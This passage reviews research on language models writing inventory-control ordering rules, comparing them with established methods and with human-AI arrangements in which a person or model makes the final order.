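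*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested four models on writing rules for problems in three fields of operations research, including inventory. Most of the inventory problems involved delayed deliveries and customers who leave if the shelf is empty. The models received a complete mathematical description and could run Python for up to an hour. In one version of the test, they wrote a rule for a single problem. In the other, they wrote one program for a whole class of problems before seeing any test cases.

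Baek compared the results only with methods that earlier papers had tested on such problems. On the 26 problems with lost customers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within 0.5% of the best of those methods or beat it every time, whether it wrote a separate rule for each problem or general programs. Claude Fable 5 did so on 25 of the 26 with separate rules and on 23 with general programs. GPT-5.1's general program was much worse. On the six problems small enough to solve exactly, it cost 30% to 79% more than the best possible policy. GPT-5.1 was also one of the models that followed average payoffs closely in the gambles, so good choices there don't guarantee good ordering rules.

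GPT-5.6 Sol's general program for fixed delivery times first estimates how much stock will be left when a new order arrives. It takes account of the goods already on their way and the sales that the shop will miss before then. If m is the average of this estimate and v its variance, the program orders

T − m − γ√v,

rounded to a whole number and kept between zero and the largest allowed order. It finds the target T and the adjustment γ by simulation. A negative γ makes the rule order more when future stock is harder to predict. With γ set to zero, this is an existing rule that was not among the comparison methods, so the model extended a known method rather than inventing a new one. Baek can't tell how much the models relied on published work.

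The rule handles goods on order properly, which the Beer Game agents often failed to do. Writing it took about ten minutes, and adapting it to each new problem took about three seconds.

A weaker model can still be useful if another program chooses the numbers. Yang, Baxi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models*, mainly used DeepSeek-V3, a conversational model. The model proposed forms of ordering rule, an optimiser tuned each rule's parameters, and the model received the results before proposing more. After ten rounds, the best rules cost 30% less on average than a well-tuned restocking rule with a fixed target. A version in which the model chose the numbers itself did much worse. Three of the rules also cut costs by about 22% across 10,064 new problems after the optimiser retuned them.

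That 30% isn't comparable with Baek's results. A fixed target is a fairly weak rule when deliveries are slow and customers don't wait, while Baek compared each model with the best of several stronger methods.

Both studies assume that someone has already described the problem correctly. Baek gave the models the exact demand distribution, and Yang and colleagues kept demand stable within each problem. A rule written for those conditions won't account for a new competitor next door unless someone tells the model to rewrite it.

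### When the rule's assumptions fail

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* measures the value of letting a model override a rule. The scores below for Gemini 3 Flash are again shares of the profit that meeting all demand exactly would earn. In the problems with unreliable deliveries, a quarter of all orders never arrived.

| Who sets the order | All 1,320 problems | Unreliable deliveries only |
| --- | --- | --- |
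| Formula | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Formula, with the model's forecasts | 0.501 | 0.218 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.538 | 0.385 |

The formula failed with unreliable deliveries because it counted lost orders as goods on their way, and it would stop ordering once those orders added up to its stock target. The model could infer that an order was lost and replace it. When deliveries were reliable, it worked best to have the model forecast demand and the formula set the order.

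Much of the model's advantage comes from a fault in the formula that a programmer could fix. Every order that arrived did so within three periods, so a formula that treated any order still outstanding after that as lost would have avoided the worst of the problem. But someone would have to foresee the fault to add that rule, and the model could respond to it without one. Giving the model the formula's advice didn't always help. GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 with or without the advice, apparently because it mostly ignored it.

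In a classroom experiment, 69 people also managed three real fashion products. Each person tried three ways of working with the formula and the model.

| Arrangement | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 |
| Person, after seeing both orders and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Model, with advice from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

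People did best when they saw the model's reasoning and made the final decision themselves. They ordered more when deliveries had gone missing and cut orders for a blazer in summer. Giving the model occasional advice worked no better than giving it none. The best arrangement therefore needs a person to check every order, which may be worthwhile for a few important products but hardly for thousands.

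The researchers also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the product, did better with the model than either the person or the model could have done alone. Nobody played the same product both with and without the model, so this estimate compares the scores of different people. The estimate can never be negative, and with about 20 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce 10% or 20%. The average benefit for individuals was clearly above zero for only one of the three products.
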